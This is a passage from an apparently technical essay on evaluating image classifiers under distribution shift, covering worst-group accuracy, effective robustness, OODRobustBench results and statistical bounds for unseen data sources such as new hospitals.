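Dong and colleagues warn against concluding that the external hospital's images are easier. Scoliosis was present in 80.3% of the internal images and 35.4% of the external ones, and the two sets also differed in resolution and in how radiologists labelled them. Radiologists kept only the 79 of 159 candidate external images in which they confirmed a finding, which may have removed the unclear cases. The external set is also small, so the 95% interval for team A's precision on it is wide, from 0.486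 to 0.673.

### Choosing a model by its worst dev set

Choosing by the worst dev set favours models with even performance. Suppose model E scores 95% on four dev sets and 84% on the fifth, while model F scores 86% on all five. This rule selects F, even though E's mean is 92.8%. With 100 examples per set, the two-point difference between the minimums has a standard error of about five points if the models' errors are independent. Choosing F would give up nearly seven points of mean accuracy for a difference that may be due to chance. When the minimums are this close, it makes more sense to choose the model with the higher mean.

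Tuning is especially unreliable when a group is small. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird in the Waterbirds dev set equally between land and water backgrounds, and they warn that tuning would be noisier on a dev set as skewed as the training set. Their dev set has about 1,200 images. With the training proportions, only about 14 would have shown waterbirds on land, so even at a true accuracy of 90%, the measured accuracy on that group would have had a standard error of eight percentage points.

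When many models are compared, picking the one with the highest minimum score biases that score upward, while taking the minimum over several sets biases it downward. Suppose 20 models are each scored on five sets of 100 examples, and all have a true accuracy of 90% and independent errors. The winner's lowest score would be about 90%, because the two biases nearly cancel. With 200 models, it would be about 91.4%. The evaluator can avoid relying on this cancellation by scoring the chosen model on fresh examples from every set.

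Dev sets from new sources are valuable when models score about the same on familiar data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many networks on Camelyon17. Those with about 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on a new hospital. The high scores show that the new hospital's images are not too hard to classify. An evaluator with only familiar dev data could easily have picked a network that was no better than chance on the new hospital.

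Koh and colleagues tune their models on a dev set with a shift similar to the test set's but from different sources. On Camelyon17, the dev set is the fourth hospital, so the score on that hospital no longer gives a fair estimate for unseen hospitals. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* instead chose the network on familiar data, which kept both new hospitals available for testing.

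### Groups without labels or data

Worst-group accuracy requires knowing which group each test example belongs to. Without that information, the evaluator can only work out how bad a group could be. If average accuracy is $a$, a group that makes up a share $s$ of the examples may have an accuracy as low as

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{1-a}{s}\right).$$

If average accuracy is 97.3%, a group making up 5% of the data could have an accuracy of 46%, and a group making up 2.7% could have an accuracy of zero. Searching the results for the worst possible group does not help, because the misclassified examples always form a group with 0% accuracy. The evaluator has to define the groups without looking at the model's errors.

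Approximate labels can still help in training. The groups in CelebA combine hair colour with sex, and Sagawa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the label for sex replaced by "wearing lipstick" and four less relevant labels, such as "smiling", which gave 64 groups. The network scored 78.9% on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% using the exact labels and 37.8% with ordinary training. But somebody had to know that a label related to sex would matter, and the true labels were still needed to measure the 78.9%.

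If a group is missing from the test data, accuracy on that group can't be measured. The guarantee for mixtures covers any combination of the five Camelyon17 hospitals but does not extend to a sixth.

### When familiar and shifted accuracy rise together

Accuracy on familiar data often predicts accuracy elsewhere, which reduces evaluators' need for new data sets. Miller and colleagues trained over 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks, and tested them on familiar and shifted data. They plotted $\Phi^{-1}$ of each accuracy, the same transformation as in Recht and colleagues' model of difficulty, and fitted a straight line. The line explained the following shares of the variation:

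| Familiar data | Shifted data | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version | 99.7% |
| ImageNet | The new test set by Recht and colleagues | 99.6% |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later years, worst region | 98.4% |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, pretrained networks | 88.1% |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, networks trained from scratch | 53.6% |

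For the satellite images, the shifted score was the lowest accuracy across regions, so accuracy on familiar data predicted worst-group accuracy well. On CIFAR-10, changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on shifted data, but rarely away from it.

As Recht and colleagues found, the ranking of models usually holds even where their scores fall. Camelyon17 and CIFAR-10 with random noise added are clear exceptions. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) even reports the reverse relationship ("ID" and "OOD" mean in and out of the training distribution).

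### Effective robustness

If shifted accuracy mostly follows familiar accuracy, a high shifted score may show only that a model is good in general. Effective robustness corrects for this by subtracting the score that the line predicts:

$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{shifted accuracy} - \beta(\text{familiar accuracy}),$$

where $\beta$ is the line fitted to a reference collection of models. In Li and colleagues' OODRobustBench, for example, a method called CARD-Deck scored 96.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 83.5% on changed ones. Its effective robustness was 5.4 points, so the line had predicted 78.1%.

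The correction helps researchers tell whether a training method does something beyond raising accuracy everywhere, but it is a poor basis for choosing a model. Li and colleagues also apply it to robust accuracy. Two of their models each had an effective robustness of 1.7 points, although one scored 31.4% under attack on changed images and the other 17.4%. The result also depends on which models researchers use to fit the line.

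Dividing shifted accuracy by familiar accuracy has a similar drawback. In *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) call an ImageNet classifier robust if its familiar accuracy is at least 75% and it keeps at least 90% of that accuracy on shifted data. A CLIP model, trained on pairs of images and captions, kept 93.8% of its 75.5% familiar accuracy under natural shifts such as drawings of the objects, while an EfficientNet kept only 80.7% of its 88.3%. Yet both were about 71% accurate on the shifted data.

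Under artificial shifts such as blur and noise, CLIP kept only 67.6% of its accuracy, which brought it to about 51%, and EfficientNet kept 81.9%, which brought it to about 72%. If the models are ranked by the lower of their accuracies under natural and artificial shifts, EfficientNet is far ahead, although only CLIP counts as robust to natural shifts. None of the models that Feuer and colleagues tested met their standard for robustness to artificial shifts.

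### Stronger shifts

A model's lead at one strength of shift can disappear at the next. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, added ten levels of random noise to handwritten digits. They trained networks on clean digits and the mildest noise, using the ordinary method and more than 20 others meant to help with data from new sources. For each method, they took the three networks that did best at level 4 and tested them on stronger noise.

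| Network and training method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Small network, Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50, spectral decoupling | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |

CAD leads Mixup by one point at level 4 but trails it by more than ten at level 6. The two versions of ResNet-50 are nearly equal at level 4 but 22 points apart at level 6. An evaluator with data only up to level 4 would have had no warning of either result.

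Selection explains part of the drop, since networks chosen for their scores at level 4 tend to have been lucky there, but it can't explain losses of 20 to 40 points within two levels. Li, Hong and colleagues suggest that some networks rely on small local details, which stay usable under mild noise but quickly become useless as it gets stronger. Testing only at the strongest level isn't safe either, because they found that training on strongly shifted data sometimes reduced accuracy under milder shifts.

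### Combining the two kinds of worst case

An evaluator can take the minimum over data sets of worst-case accuracy. If $x_{ij}$ is input $i$ of data set $j$, the score is

$$\min_{j}\;\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n_j}\;\min_{x' \in N(x_{ij})} \mathbf{1}[f(x') \text{ is correct}].$$

In practice, an attack approximates the inner minimum. Failures the attack misses make the score too high, while chance makes the outer minimum too low, so the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value.

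OODRobustBench provides the data for such a score but averages over the data sets. For each model, Li and colleagues ran an attack on the ordinary test set, four other collections of images with the same classes, and 75 corrupted versions of the test set (15 corruptions at five severities). Because each model needed 80 runs, they chose an attack that gives similar results to AutoAttack but is about 32 times as fast.

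| Models trained for | Mean loss of robust accuracy on changed data | Predicted limit on changed data |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 18 points | 66% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 20 points | 71% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 27 points | 43% |

The mean loss of 18 points understates the worst loss. On CIFAR10-R, which contains drawings and other renditions, the $\ell_\infty$ models lost 38 points on average. Taking each model's lowest accuracy across the data sets would therefore give a mean loss of at least 38 points.

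The weights in the average matter too. The four other collections make up half of the overall score and the corrupted versions make up the other half, so each collection counts for 12.5% and each corrupted version for about 0.7%. The model that lost 46 points under Gaussian noise also lost 43 and 38 points under two other kinds of noise. Together, these losses lower its overall score on changed data by only about four points. Even so, they and its results under unfamiliar attacks were enough to move it from 22nd place on ordinary data to 57th.

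Averaging can also hide a model's low score. One model ranked 70th on ordinary data and scored only 32.4% on changed data, but it came third overall because it scored 46.2% against attacks it had not trained for. If models were ranked by the lower of these two scores, at least ten others would place above it.

Li and colleagues conclude that progress on ordinary data brings diminishing returns, because the best models lose the most points on changed data. In their main table, the top model lost 26 points of robust accuracy and the bottom one lost 18. But the top model kept 63% of its robust accuracy and the bottom one kept 58%, so the top model's relative loss was slightly smaller.

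The predicted limits come from extending the fitted line to a model with 100% robust accuracy on ordinary images. This is far beyond the data, since no CIFAR-10 model in the $\ell_\infty$ table exceeded 71%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human accuracy at about 90%. If that is the realistic ceiling, the limit of 66% would fall to just under 60%. For some shifts the line is almost flat. In fog, for example, robust accuracy rises by about one point for every ten-point rise on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

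A good fit over all models can also be misleading. For noise, fog, contrast and CIFAR10-R, the relationship weakened when Li and colleagues left out the weaker models, so the exceptions were mostly among the strongest models, the ones an evaluator would choose between. On CIFAR-10, accuracy without an attack showed no clear relationship with robust accuracy on changed data, so it was no substitute for accuracy under attack. CARD-Deck, for example, had high effective robustness on accuracy but scored only 1.0% under attack on ordinary images and 0.5% on changed ones.

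Unlabelled data may help to extend the collection. For two shifts, Li and colleagues found that how often two models agreed under attack on familiar images predicted how often they agreed on shifted ones. A linear fit explained 99% and 95% of the variation. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an evaluator might use it to estimate robust accuracy on images from a new source. The estimate would still depend on the new source following a similar linear relationship, and Camelyon17 shows that it may not.

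### Sources outside the collection

The worst score in a fixed collection is weak evidence about other sources unless the collection contains many sources. Suppose an evaluator picks hospitals at random and the model reaches the required accuracy at all $k$ of them. By the same argument as for random perturbations, the 95% upper bound on the share of hospitals where it would fall short is $1 - 0.05^{1/k}$. This is 78% for two hospitals and 45% for five, and it takes 29 hospitals to bring it below 10%. More images from the same hospitals would make each hospital's score more precise but would not lower the bound.

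Even that calculation assumes that sources are chosen at random, which they rarely are. Koh and colleagues picked data sets for WILDS where the shift caused a large drop in performance and left out others where it didn't. This makes the collection useful for developing better methods, but its average drop does not estimate the drop on a typical new source. Even a random sample of today's hospitals would not cover later changes, such as the scanners they will buy next year.
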